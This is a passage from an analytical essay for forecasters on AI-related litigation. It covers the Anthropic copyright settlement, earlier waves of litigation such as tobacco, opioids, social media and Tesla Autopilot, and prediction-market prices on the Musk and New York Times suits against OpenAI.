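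Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, to review the class certification. Trial was due to begin in December. In late August the parties announced a settlement, and in September they disclosed that it was for $1.5 billion, about $3,100 a book before lawyers' fees. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files.

Alsup first declined to approve the deal and asked for more detail about the list of books and the claims process. He gave preliminary approval on September 25, 2025. The agreement called for $300 million within days of that order, another $300 million after final approval, and two payments of $450 million plus interest, due within 12 and 24 months of the preliminary order, so the last is due in September 2027. Final approval is a separate step that objecting class members can appeal, so a forecaster should check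 the docket before treating the whole sum as paid.

### What the $1.5 billion paid for

Almost all of Anthropic's settlement payment was for piracy. The settlement list includes only books from the two pirate libraries, although Anthropic had also trained on books it bought and scanned. If Anthropic had paid because it feared losing on the training claims, it would have had reason to settle with the owners of the purchased books too.

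The rules on damages support this reading. A copyright owner who chooses statutory damages gets one award per work in a case, however many times the defendant infringed it. Overturning the fair-use ruling on training would not have given the authors a second award for the same pirated books, though it might have helped them persuade a jury to choose a higher figure within the statutory range. But the agreement also releases Anthropic from claims over its past training on the listed books, so a small part of the $1.5 billion may have paid for that protection. It doesn't release claims about what Claude writes or about future training.

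The strength of the piracy claim is harder to infer from the payment. Leaving trial costs aside, $3,100 a book fits a company that was certain to lose and expected a jury to award about that much, or one that saw an even chance of losing and expected an award of $6,200 a book. The total payment is also close to the expected cost of a 2% chance of the $72 billion maximum. A company that feared ruin would have paid extra to remove even a small chance of that verdict. Anthropic could afford to, because it had just raised $13 billion from investors.

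A forecaster asking whether courts will accept fair use for training should therefore update on Alsup's ruling and ignore the payment. Anthropic had won on that issue, so reading the $1.5 billion as a defeat for AI training would have moved the forecast in the wrong direction. An insurer covering any developer that downloaded books from a pirate library should take the payment seriously, because later plaintiffs can cite the amount. The settlement also ended Anthropic's request to the Ninth Circuit, so no appellate court reviewed the class certification or either half of Alsup's fair-use ruling.

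### Six things to look up

Before changing a forecast because of a settlement, a forecaster can check the following.

1. **Timing against rulings.** The useful questions are which ruling came just before the settlement and which would have come next. A settlement just after class certification mostly reflects the size of the claim. One that follows a hostile hearing in an appellate court is much better evidence about doctrine, because the party paying has just heard the judges who would make the rule.
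2. **Disclosed terms.** The total means little without the number of claims it covers and the list of claims the plaintiffs gave up. Class settlements need a judge's approval, which makes most of their terms public, while settlements with individuals usually stay private. A collection of known AI payments will therefore contain too many class actions.
3. **Parallel suits.** The relevant number is how much more the defendant would have to pay elsewhere after a loss. It covers only the suits that the same ruling would affect. Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord* reported that more than 1,300 other school districts had filed suits like the one the companies settled, and with that many suits waiting, the payment says little about the odds in one.
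4. **Insurance.** An insurer may be paying, and it may also control the decision to settle. In many states, an insurer that unreasonably refuses to settle within the policy limit can owe the whole verdict, even the part above the limit. If a developer has $2 million of coverage against a $10 million claim, the plaintiff's lawyer has good reason to demand exactly $2 million. A payment at a round number like that may reveal the size of the policy and little about the risk.
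5. **Solvency.** A company can't lose more than it has. If the developer in the first example were worth only $6 million, the user would accept $1.3 million and the developer would pay at most $2 million. An outsider who divided a payment in that range by the $10 million claim would put her chance between 13% and 20%, when the two sides actually put it at 30% and 25%. The correction runs the other way if a rich co-defendant is paying.
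6. **Changes in conduct.** A company that redesigns its product gives up revenue from all its users, so the change can be better evidence of what it expects from courts than a payment to one family. But the date matters. Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chats for users under 18 in October 2025, more than two months before it settled, while the Federal Trade Commission was also investigating chatbots' effects on children. A forecaster can't tell how much of that change came from the lawsuits and how much from the regulator, and the settlement can't have caused it.

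## Comparing earlier waves of litigation

The day a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and Google in March 2026, Bloomberg Government warned in *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial* (2026) that the loss could put both companies in the same category as tobacco and opioid makers. People say much the same about chatbot companies. Past waves of litigation let a forecaster compare the early signs with what the courts later did. The early signs often had little connection to the outcome, and choosing a different wave can reverse the forecast.

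### Tobacco

Smokers began suing cigarette makers over lung cancer in 1954. By 1959 none had won a verdict, but a forecaster would have had good reason to expect a win soon, because doctors had linked smoking to cancer and courts were making it easier for injured customers to sue manufacturers without proving carelessness.

The most encouraging early case came from Florida, where a smoker named Edwin Green sued American Tobacco in 1957 and died soon afterward. In 1960 a jury agreed that cigarettes had helped kill him, but found that the company could not have known of the danger, so his family lost. The federal appeals court asked the Florida Supreme Court whether that ignorance was a defense, and in *Green v. American Tobacco Co.* (1963) the state court answered that it was not. The company had lost its best argument but still won the second trial, where the jury decided that cigarettes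 were reasonably fit for the public to smoke. In 1969 the full appeals court let that verdict stand.

The rules then became less favorable to smokers. In 1965 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law judges often adopt, wrote that good tobacco is "not unreasonably dangerous merely because the effects of smoking may be harmful". Jurors tended to blame smokers for smoking. Between 1954 and 1994 no smoker collected damages from a cigarette company. The family of Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey smoker, came closest. In 1988 a jury awarded her husband $400,000, although it held her 80% responsible for her own illness. An appeals court threw out the award, and in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992) the Supreme Court held that the federal labeling law barred many failure-to-warn claims but allowed others, such as fraud. The family dropped the case a few months later.

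Tobacco litigation changed in 1994, when someone sent a University of California researcher thousands of pages of internal documents from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. In one from 1963, the company's own lawyer had written, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". The same month, Mississippi sued the industry to recover the costs of treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance program. The companies couldn't argue that the state had chosen to smoke, as they could with individual smokers. Other states also sued. The companies settled with four states individually and, in November 1998, with the other 46 together for about $206 billion over 25 years.

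Courts had barely tested the states' theory. Iowa's highest court rejected much of that state's case a few months before the settlement, but Iowa still received its share of the money. In 1999 the federal appeals courts in New York and Philadelphia threw out similar suits by union health funds, ruling that the funds' losses were too remote from the companies' conduct. By then, suing over the cost of other people's illness had produced the largest payment in the history of American litigation but little law for the next plaintiff to cite. A forecaster looking back over the five years since 1994 would have concluded from the payment that such suits work.

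Smokers eventually got a rule they could use, but only in Florida and 52 years after the first suits. In *Engle v. Liggett Group* (2006), the state's Supreme Court broke up a class action but let its members sue individually and rely on the first jury's findings, including that cigarettes are addictive and defective. Thousands sued, and many won.

### Opioids

The opioid suits followed the approach that states had first used against tobacco companies. Patients who became addicted to prescription painkillers had mostly lost when they sued the makers, partly because many had misused the drugs. In 2014 two California counties and the city of Chicago sued instead, and thousands of other governments joined them over the next few years.

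Many of these suits relied on public nuisance, an old doctrine about interference with rights that everyone shares, such as by blocking a road or polluting a river. The usual remedy is "abatement", which means making the person responsible pay for the cleanup. The governments argued that drug companies had flooded towns with opioids and should pay for treatment and prevention. Public nuisance appeals to governments because they don't have to prove which pill harmed which patient.

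Five years into the opioid litigation, the public nuisance theory looked strong. In August 2019 an Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $572 million, later corrected to $465 million. Two months later, four companies settled with two Ohio counties for $260 million, hours before the first federal trial. At the end of 2019, a forecaster could reasonably have estimated a 70% or higher chance that appellate courts would accept the theory.

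In November 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court reversed the Johnson & Johnson judgment, holding that the state's nuisance law does not cover making, marketing and selling a lawful product. The same month, a jury in Cleveland found three pharmacy chains liable to two other Ohio counties, and the judge later set the payment at about $650 million. The federal appeals court asked the Ohio Supreme Court whether state law allowed the nuisance claim. In December 2024 the Ohio Supreme Court answered that the state's product liability statute had abolished such claims, which removed the basis for the award.

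The later rulings are mixed. In 2022 a federal trial judge in West Virginia ruled for three drug distributors. The state's highest court declined to say whether nuisance law covered them. In October 2025 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for that region, predicted that the state court would hold that it did, and revived the case.

The companies still agreed to settlements totaling nearly $54 billion. Johnson & Johnson and the three largest distributors agreed to pay up to $26 billion, three pharmacy chains about $13.8 billion, and the drug makers Teva and Allergan about $6.6 billion. Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, and its owners agreed to pay $7.4 billion, a figure that Fortune (2026) compares with later deals.

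The order of events matters most for a forecaster. Johnson & Johnson and the distributors announced their deal in July 2021, four months before the Oklahoma ruling, and completed it three months after. That ruling was the leading appellate decision and favored the companies, but the settlement amount hardly changed. The deal ended thousands of suits in dozens of states, and one state's court could change the odds in only a few of them. Someone who inferred the law from the payments would have believed in 2022 that public nuisance claims were succeeding, when courts had just begun to reject them.

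An insurer who predicted in 2019 that drug companies would pay tens of billions of dollars was right, even if she relied on a legal theory that the supreme courts of Oklahoma and Ohio later rejected. A lawyer who used the same evidence to predict that courts would accept the theory was wrong in those two states.

### Social media

The first suits accusing social media companies of addicting children date from 2022, so this wave is in its fifth year. It is the closest to the chatbot suits in time and subject, and some of the same lawyers work on both.

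The judges in the early rulings let the suits proceed, but for different reasons. In October 2023, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of a California state court held that the platforms are not "products" under product liability law, but that the families had adequately pleaded negligence. A month later Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in charge of hundreds of similar suits, rejected the companies' claims to immunity under the First Amendment and Section 230 but dismissed some of the design-defect claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta, Google, TikTok Must Face Hundreds of Addiction Suits* (2023). She considered the platforms' features one at a time and allowed the claims about some of them to proceed.

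The first trial in Kuhl's group was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides value the others. TikTok and Snap settled before it started (News4JAX, 2026). On March 25, 2026, the jury found that Meta and Google were negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in the harm to the plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman. Meta's share of the $6 million in damages was $4.2 million and Google's was $1.8 million, according to Reuters' *Meta, Google lose US case over social media harm to kids* (2026). In June Kuhl refused the companies a new trial and again rejected their Section 230 argument (Insurance Journal, *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case*, 2026). Fortune reported in July that both companies had appealed.

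The second test trial ended without a verdict. Meta settled with an 18-year-old from Mississippi during jury selection, leaving Snap to face her and a 16-year-old girl (*Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026)). Snap then settled with both (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). Only one of these Los Angeles trials has therefore reached a verdict, and the plaintiff won it.

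#### New Mexico

In a different kind of case, the state of New Mexico sued Meta for violating its Unfair Practices Act and creating a public nuisance. After a trial of nearly seven weeks, a Santa Fe jury took less than a day to find that Meta had violated the act, according to Tech Policy Press. The penalty was $375 million. A judge then heard the nuisance claim without a jury. On August 6 he held that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and ordered the company to put $567 million into a five-year fund, but he refused the state's request to make it redesign its recommendation algorithms, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. He treated the fund as a cleanup cost because New Mexico law generally doesn't allow money damages for a statutory nuisance, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

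This is the legal theory that failed in Oklahoma. In New Mexico, too, a trial judge ordered a company selling a lawful service to pay for abatement, and Meta has said it will appeal. A forecaster could use the opioid rulings as a small reference class. One of the three appellate decisions above favored the governments, so the small-sample formula from the discussion of base rates gives New Mexico's nuisance ruling a (1 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 40%, chance of surviving. Excluding Ohio, because that court relied on an Ohio statute, raises the estimate to 50%. Neither estimate is very reliable, but both are well below what a $567 million order might suggest.

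#### The settlement with the states

The largest payment came from state suits under consumer protection laws and the federal children's privacy law. In June 2026 Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to decide the case without a trial, because the sides disputed facts about deception, harmful design and Meta's knowledge of users under 13 (JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026)). The trial began on August 18. Eight days later Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, while Texas announced its own deal for more than $1 billion.

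Under the main deal, Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion only if other major platforms adopt comparable protections for young users, according to Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*. Headlines gave the maximum, about $17 billion. Gonzalez Rogers, who approved the deal the same day, questioned whether the other platforms would adopt such protections, since they were not parties to the case (Daily Journal). The minimum averages about $1.2 billion a year, while Meta spends more than $100 billion a year on capital projects.

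The Meta settlement is a good test of the formula for estimating a plaintiff's chance of winning from a settlement payment. Ars Technica's *Meta can't stop states' $1.4 trillion lawsuit from going to trial* (2026) reports that Meta valued the states' demands at more than $1.4 trillion in a court filing. Dividing $12.1 billion by that figure gives 0.9%, which is clearly too low an estimate of the states' chance of winning. Meta had every reason to make the demands look absurd, and the states also got terms that the formula doesn't count. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for teenagers, which only a parent can lift, and an overnight block.

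The deal adds nothing to legal doctrine. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and JURIST notes that the agreement expressly sets no legal standard of care outside the participating jurisdictions. The deal also does not resolve suits by individuals and school districts.

#### What the appellate courts have decided

The companies sought an early, binding ruling on Section 230 from the Ninth Circuit. On August 10 the court held that they had appealed too soon and let more than 3,000 federal suits continue (Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026)). The judges did not rule on the merits, as EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) points out, though some readers took the decision as a defeat for Section 230. EPIC, a digital rights group, had filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs. The decision deserves almost no weight in a forecast of how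 courts will interpret Section 230, but it delays any answer until a trial ends.

The ruling that does count is the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc., & another* (2026). In April the state's highest court held unanimously that Section 230 does not bar claims that Meta designed Instagram to induce compulsive use and misled the public about its safety. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, noted the same day that the court had not yet decided whether Meta broke state law or whether the First Amendment protects it (Volokh (2026), in *Massachusetts High Court*). Meta asked the US Supreme Court for more time to seek review. But Massachusetts was among the 47 states that settled in August, so the courts are now unlikely to decide either question in its case, and the case is unlikely to reach the US Supreme Court. The Section 230 holding remains binding on the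 state's lower courts.

A forecaster in late 2026 would therefore say that social media companies will keep paying and that jurors are willing to punish them. She would have only one high court's ruling on immunity, and no appellate ruling on whether designing an addictive app is negligent.

### What carries over to chatbots

For a chatbot plaintiff, the most useful idea in the social media rulings is the distinction between an app's features and the content it delivers. Judge Conway made a similar distinction in *Garcia*. It works well for complaints about missing age checks, nighttime notifications or a lack of parental controls, which chatbots and social networks share, but less well when the words themselves cause the injury. If a teenager sees a harmful video, a family can blame the feed that served it rather than the video. A chatbot writes the harmful message itself, so the family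 has no separate feed to blame.

Kuhl's reasoning is easier to apply to chatbots. She held that social media platforms are not products but still let the families sue for negligence, and the only Los Angeles verdict rests on the negligence claim. If courts hold that a chatbot is not a product, Ana's second question resolves No, but an insurer who took that to mean there was no risk could still owe money on every policy.

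The Section 230 rulings matter less for chatbots than headlines suggest. Platforms have argued that every design claim is really a complaint about users' posts, for which the statute shields them from liability. That argument is weaker for a chatbot company because nobody else wrote the text. So a platform's loss on Section 230 barely changes the odds for a chatbot maker, which was likely to lose on that point anyway. If the Supreme Court sided with the platforms, chatbot plaintiffs could still argue that their cases are different.

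Proof of causation also differs in a way that could help either side. The Los Angeles plaintiff had to show that years of scrolling contributed to a mental illness that many things can cause. In a chatbot case, jurors can read a transcript of what the user wrote and what the software answered. A transcript in which the chatbot discussed suicide methods is far more direct evidence than testimony about an endless feed. But a transcript in which the user described plans made long before he opened the app may defeat the claim.

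The states' suits are the earlier cases that carry over best to AI. Of the ten states known to have sued OpenAI by the end of November, all but Florida had joined the settlement with Meta. Eight of the ten sued on October 14, seven weeks after that deal, mostly with the same kind of claim as against Meta, that the company deceived the public about safety. A state making this claim doesn't have to prove that a chatbot caused any particular death. The New Mexico judge's order against Meta already includes restrictions on AI chatbots, PBS reported, though it applies only to children in that state.

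### Driver assistance

Tesla's Autopilot steers and brakes on some roads but requires the driver to stay alert. Families of people killed in crashes began suing in 2019. These cases resemble the chatbot suits because the software made a mistake, the company had warned that it might, and a person could have caught the mistake.

Tesla won the first two trials, both in California in 2023. One concerned a driver who claimed that Autopilot had failed when the car hit a median, and the other a crash that killed a driver and badly injured his passengers. In April 2024 the company settled with the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, just before trial. Five years into the litigation, a forecaster would have concluded from this record that jurors blame drivers.

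In *Benavides*, a federal jury in Miami held Tesla 33% responsible in August 2025 for a fatal 2019 crash in Florida. George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on when he bent down to look for his phone. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had earlier turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. Within weeks of the verdict, it settled other suits in California.

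Part of the difference is who was suing. The people in the 2023 cases had been in the Tesla. Benavides and Angulo were standing beside a parked car and had never agreed to anything or read any warning. Tobacco litigation shows a similar contrast, since smokers had chosen to smoke but the states that sued had made no such choice.

In a fatal crash in Texas, federal investigators found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. McGee also had his foot on the accelerator, and the Miami jurors still put a third of the blame on Tesla. The Texas finding is therefore not enough to predict a win for the company, because the driver's mistake does not settle what the software and the marketing contributed to the crash.

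The eventual rule is still undecided. 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the car site Electrek, describes a brief filed in July 2026 by the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia. They asked the federal appeals court to throw out the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, the cap they say Florida law sets. That would cut the punitive award to about $129 million and the total from $243 million to about $172 million. They argue that excessive punitive damages discourage innovation that benefits society. Florida, which led the brief, was also the first state to sue OpenAI, so a state's position on liability can depend on which technology company is involved.

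Five months before the Miami verdict, a Florida state appeals court held in *Tesla v. Banner* (2025) that the family of another man killed while using Autopilot could not seek punitive damages. An insurer forecasting the Miami payment might reasonably discount the $200 million in punitive damages heavily and the $43 million in compensatory damages much less. New legislation could also matter, though a bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems stalled in the Florida Senate in March 2026.

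Buyers who say Tesla oversold its cars' abilities have brought a separate class action. Tesla has asked the Ninth Circuit to decertify the class, arguing that nothing shows every member saw the claim at issue on its website (Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*). The buyers don't have to prove a defect or an injury, so their case belongs with the states' deception suits and offers little evidence about crashes.

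### The waves people forget

All four of these waves led to large payments or verdicts, but they are not a random sample. People remember the tobacco litigation because the companies paid. Applying the small-sample formula to these waves would give the next one a 5/6, or 83%, chance of the same outcome. That estimate would reflect survivorship bias, the error of judging a group by the members that lasted long enough to be noticed.

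Suppose lawyers started 20 waves of suits against new industries, and five ended in large payments. If people remember four of the five successes and two of the 15 failures, they will think two-thirds of waves succeed, when the true share is a quarter.

One forgotten wave resembles the chatbot suits more than any of the four famous ones does. From the 1970s to the early 2000s, families sued the makers of television programs, records and games over suicides and killings. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court ruled against the parents of a 19-year-old who had shot himself while listening to Ozzy Osbourne. In *Watters v. TSR* (1990), the Sixth Circuit ruled against a mother who blamed the game Dungeons & Dragons for her son's suicide. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), the parents of three girls killed by a 14-year-old at a Kentucky high school sued the makers of video games,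 a film and websites he had used. The Sixth Circuit held that the companies could not have foreseen the killings, and that the ideas and images in their works are not products.

The families lost nearly all of these cases, usually before trial. The best-known exception is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), in which the Fourth Circuit let relatives of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. The publisher settled two years later.

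Chatbot plaintiffs can answer these precedents by pointing out that a record plays the same song to everyone, while a chatbot responds to one person, who may have just told it that he wants to die. That makes the harm much easier to foresee. This is a good argument, but accepting it would require judges to depart from a long line of decisions, which anyone who compares chatbots only with tobacco will miss.

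### Choosing an analogy

| | Tobacco | Opioids | Social media | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 1954 (smokers), 1994 (states) | 2014 (local governments) | 2022 | 2019 |
| Early rulings | Florida's high court helps smokers in 1963, but jurors don't | Oklahoma judge orders a $465 million payment in 2019 | Judges let many claims proceed in 2023 | Tesla wins both trials in 2023 |
| Payments | About $206 billion to 46 states | Nearly $54 billion | At least $12.1 billion to 47 states, and over $1 billion to Texas | $243 million verdict, on appeal |
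| Rule so far | None that is general; Florida smokers can use a 2006 ruling | Nuisance theory rejected in Oklahoma and Ohio, accepted by a federal court for West Virginia | Section 230 is no bar in Massachusetts; most else is undecided | No appellate answer on fault |
| Reasonable forecast after five years | Smokers will soon win | The nuisance theory works | Companies will keep paying; the rule is open | Jurors will blame drivers |
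| Result | Wrong for four decades | Right about money, wrong about the rule in two states | Unknown | Wrong in the next big trial |

A forecaster deciding which wave to use can ask whether the old suits relied on the same legal theory, needed the same proof of causation and had the same kind of plaintiff. An analogy that fails on all three counts is only a story, however large the payments were. The answers depend on the particular chatbot suit:

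- **The Ohio man with kidney failure.** He would claim a defective product and a missing warning, he used the product himself, and he would have to show that he relied on its answer. The closest match is the two suits over Tesla crashes that went to trial in 2023 and failed. Doctors can at least prove what the two medicines did to him.
- **A family whose child died by suicide.** The Los Angeles trial matches on all three counts, except that the product in that case did not write the messages. The record and game cases match nearly as well, and the families lost them.
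- **The victims of the Florida State University shooting.** They are bystanders like Benavides and Angulo, but a criminal's choice stands between the software and the injury, as it did in *James*.
- **A state alleging deception.** The states' case against Meta matches closely. The 1998 tobacco settlement matches only on the plaintiff, because those states were mainly seeking medical costs.

Most suits will match more than one wave, and the forecaster can weight each wave by how many of the three questions it matches on. Suppose she is estimating the chance that an appellate court will let the shooting victims' claim proceed. She would put it at 10% based on the record in cases like *James*, and at 50% based on Tesla's bystander case, *Benavides*, if it survives appeal. *James* matches on causation and the kind of plaintiff, and *Benavides* only on the plaintiff, so she counts *James* twice.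 Her starting figure is (10% + 10% + 50%) / 3, or about 23%.

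## Prediction markets, lawyers and statistical models as forecasters

The 23% estimate for the Florida shooting victims came from one forecaster's reading of earlier cases. Traders, lawyers and statistical modelers also make forecasts about courts, and anyone can check their accuracy. Traders are the easiest to check because they commit to a number. Their best-documented market on an AI company's case is on Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI.

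### Musk's price

In January 2026, prediction markets gave Musk a 67.3% chance of winning his case against OpenAI, according to Capital Brief's *Is Elon Musk winning his court fight over OpenAI?*. By early March, the Kalshi contract stood at 40% on Solflare. It had risen to 58% when the trial opened in Oakland on April 27, according to Semafor.

Musk testified first, telling the court, "It is not OK to steal a charity." Within a few hours, the Kalshi price of a Musk win had dropped about eight points to 53.5%, as Danny Gallagher wrote on Kalshi's own news site. Musk spent three days on the stand and clashed with OpenAI's lawyer. A court filing then showed that he had texted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about a deal just before the trial. The price was about 34% on May 2 and 40% on May 6, according to *Musk's Odds Of Beating OpenAI Just Dropped 20 Points On Kalshi* (2026), from the finance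 newsletter Briefs. On May 15, the day after closing arguments, it fell 13 points to 21%, according to the market-analysis firm Octagon AI (2026).

The nine jurors began deliberating the following Monday and took less than two hours. They found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Because Musk lost, the Brier score at each date is the square of the price.

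| Date in 2026 | Musk's chance, according to traders | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| January | 67.3% | 0.45 |
| Early March | 40% | 0.16 |
| April 27, trial opens | 58% | 0.34 |
| April 28, Musk's first day of testimony | 53.5% | 0.29 |
| May 2 | 34% | 0.12 |
| May 6 | 40% | 0.16 |
| May 15, after closing arguments | 21% | 0.04 |

### What one verdict can show

The scores mostly improve toward the end, but all seven come from the same verdict, so they can't show whether the market was well calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 60% likely happen about 60% of the time, and checking that takes many events.

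The arithmetic shows how little one verdict can reveal. If the real chance of an event is *q* and a forecaster says *p*, her average score over many such events is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first term is luck, which no forecaster can avoid, and the second is the forecaster's own error. Suppose Musk's real chance when the trial opened was 40%. Over many such trials, a trader who said 58% would have an average score of 0.27, and one who said 40% would average 0.24. But in the four in ten trials that Musk won, the trader with the correct probability would score worse, at 0.36 against 0.18. It would take about 120 unrelated trials for the better forecaster's expected lead to reach twice its standard error.

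The fall from 58% to about 20% doesn't show that the opening price was wrong either. If a price is fair, a trader who buys at 58 cents and plans to sell if the price falls to 20 cents should break even on average. Let *h* be the chance that it falls to 20. If the price never falls that far, Musk wins and the contract pays $1, so 58 = 20*h* + 100(1 − *h*), and *h* is 52.5%. The true figure is a little lower, because a price can jump straight from above 20 cents to zero. Even so, a fair price of 58% will fall to 20% in about half of cases.

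It is also unclear whether the traders foresaw the reason for the verdict. Eric Zitzewitz, an economist at Dartmouth, told CNBC that traders were reacting to press coverage, which was critical of Musk's performance as a witness. But the jurors answered only questions about the filing deadline, according to The Decoder (2026). Octagon AI listed the deadline among the defenses that traders may have been weighing. Still, a price that reflects press coverage adds little information for a forecaster who has already read that coverage.

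### Volume and gaps between exchanges

Trading on the Kalshi contract had reached about $890,000 by May 7, and trading on Polymarket's version eventually reached $915,000, according to Accrue. Zitzewitz thinks traders prefer markets that are about to settle and that trading attracts more trading, which would explain why so much money arrived during the trial.

Polymarket's price for Yes was 25 cents on the day of the verdict, while Kalshi's had been 21 cents the Friday before. If both prices had been available at once, a trader could have bought Yes on Kalshi and No on Polymarket for 96 cents and collected $1 whoever won. Fees would have taken some of the 4 cents, and the bets weren't quite identical. Kalshi accepted reports of a settlement payment only from a fixed list of sources, while Polymarket accepted any consensus of credible reporting, so the trader could have lost both bets if only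 outlets off Kalshi's list had reported a payment. Gaps of a few cents can last, and they don't mean that traders on the two sites disagree.

The gap with Manifold, the play-money site, was larger. Its traders gave Musk a 47% chance in early May, when Kalshi's price was between 34% and 40%. Manifold's question counted a win on any material claim and included appeals, so the wording probably accounted for some of the difference.

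The case was a dispute about a charity's promises, so it was never good evidence about AI liability. An appeal is unlikely to change that, because even a successful one would probably produce a rule about filing deadlines. Musk called the outcome "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would struggle there because the date by which he should have sued is a question of fact.

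### The New York Times contract

Kalshi also has a contract on *The New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI, which is closer to a question of doctrine. Gallagher reported a price of 70.5% on the day Musk first testified. By June 3, 2026, it had fallen to 57%, according to ClearMarket's *Will The New York Times win its lawsuit against OpenAI?* (2026). That price predates the Third Circuit's ruling against Ross and the motions now before Judge Stein, so a forecaster would need a newer one.

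She should also look up the trading volume. Kalshi's *New York Times wins OpenAI lawsuit?*, an earlier snapshot that is probably from 2025, lists Yes at 34 cents after $29,186 of trading. ClearMarket's total in June 2026 was $30,431. If both totals are right, people traded about $1,250 while the price rose from 34% to 70.5% and fell back to 57%. They traded $13 in the 24 hours before ClearMarket's snapshot. One person with a few hundred dollars could have set the price that Gallagher reported.

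The contract pays if the federal trial court in Manhattan finds OpenAI liable for copyright infringement "or any of the counts alleged by the Times" by the end of 2027. Stein might hold that training is fair use but that ChatGPT infringed by repeating some articles word for word. The contract would then pay even though OpenAI had won on the question that matters most to other developers. If the price is informative at all, it is therefore an upper limit on the chance that Stein rejects fair use for training.

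A ruling on liability alone could also count immediately under the *Times* contract. Unlike Kalshi's template for the Musk contract, its terms don't require the court to set damages first. They also don't mention settlement, so Yes presumably pays nothing if the parties settle before any finding of liability.

Manifold's forecasts for the *New York Times* suit against OpenAI depend heavily on how the question is worded. In July 2025, its market *New York Times vs. OpenAI* gave 25% to a *Times* win, 20% to an OpenAI win, 32% to a settlement and 23% to any other outcome. Another Manifold market, *Will the New York Times (NYT) achieve a favorable outcome*, was priced at 78% because it also counts a settlement with money or other concessions as favorable.

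The figures are hard to reconcile. A 32% chance of settlement leaves at most 68% for a ruling, yet Kalshi's price reached 70.5% nine months later. Either traders had come to think a settlement much less likely, or some hadn't considered how a settlement would affect their contract. Manifold also gave the case a 52% chance of going to the Supreme Court. If a third of such cases settle, about three-quarters of the rest would have to get there, which is far too many unless "going to" the Court includes petitions it denies.

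Two questions about the suit have passed their deadlines. Manifold's traders put 4% on the *Times* getting at least $1 billion before 2026. It didn't, so they scored 0.002. Good Judgment Open's *will a federal court issue any injunctive relief for the NY Times* (2025) asked whether a court would order OpenAI or Microsoft to change how it used the newspaper's material before January 1, 2026. The crowd on this forecasting site, which grew out of Tetlock's research, put the chance at 19.8% during 2025. Stein hadn't ruled on the merits by the deadline, so the answer was almost certainly No and the score about 0.04. Lower scores are better, so 0.04 is good, but someone who answered 3% because lawsuits are slow would have scored 0.001.

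### Markets against models in elections

The best evidence that traders can beat other forecasters comes from elections. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compares Kalshi and Polymarket with poll-based forecasting models. In the national presidential race, every market-based forecast was more accurate than every poll-based model. Kalshi also beat all the poll-based models in the state and Senate races.

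The exceptions are more useful for interpreting a market price on a lawsuit. Kalshi's markets on individual House districts ran for only six days, and the study found that low volume weakened traders' incentives and made those prices less accurate. In the markets on which party would control the House, a bettor who trusted the polling site FiveThirtyEight would have earned 32 cents for each dollar bet against Kalshi's prices and 40 cents against Polymarket's.

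Many of these races were also decided on the same night, and they tend to swing together, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent races would. The same is true of the AI suits that share lawyers and arguments.

Most markets are thinly traded. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which sorts contracts on the two exchanges by subject, reports a median of 127 lifetime trades for Kalshi's politics markets, the highest median of any subject. The Musk contract traded much more than a typical market. The *Times* contract may be closer to what a forecaster of AI liability will usually find.

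### Lawyers

In the first week of the Musk trial, while Kalshi's price was still above 50%, the journalist Jeremy Kahn wrote that "Most legal analysts say Musk's case is weak". *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) quoted the line after the verdict. The analysts were right, but nobody can score them because they didn't give a number. If "weak" meant a 30% chance of winning, they would have scored 0.09, against 0.34 for the market on opening day. Kahn also wrongly assumed that Musk would settle at the last minute.

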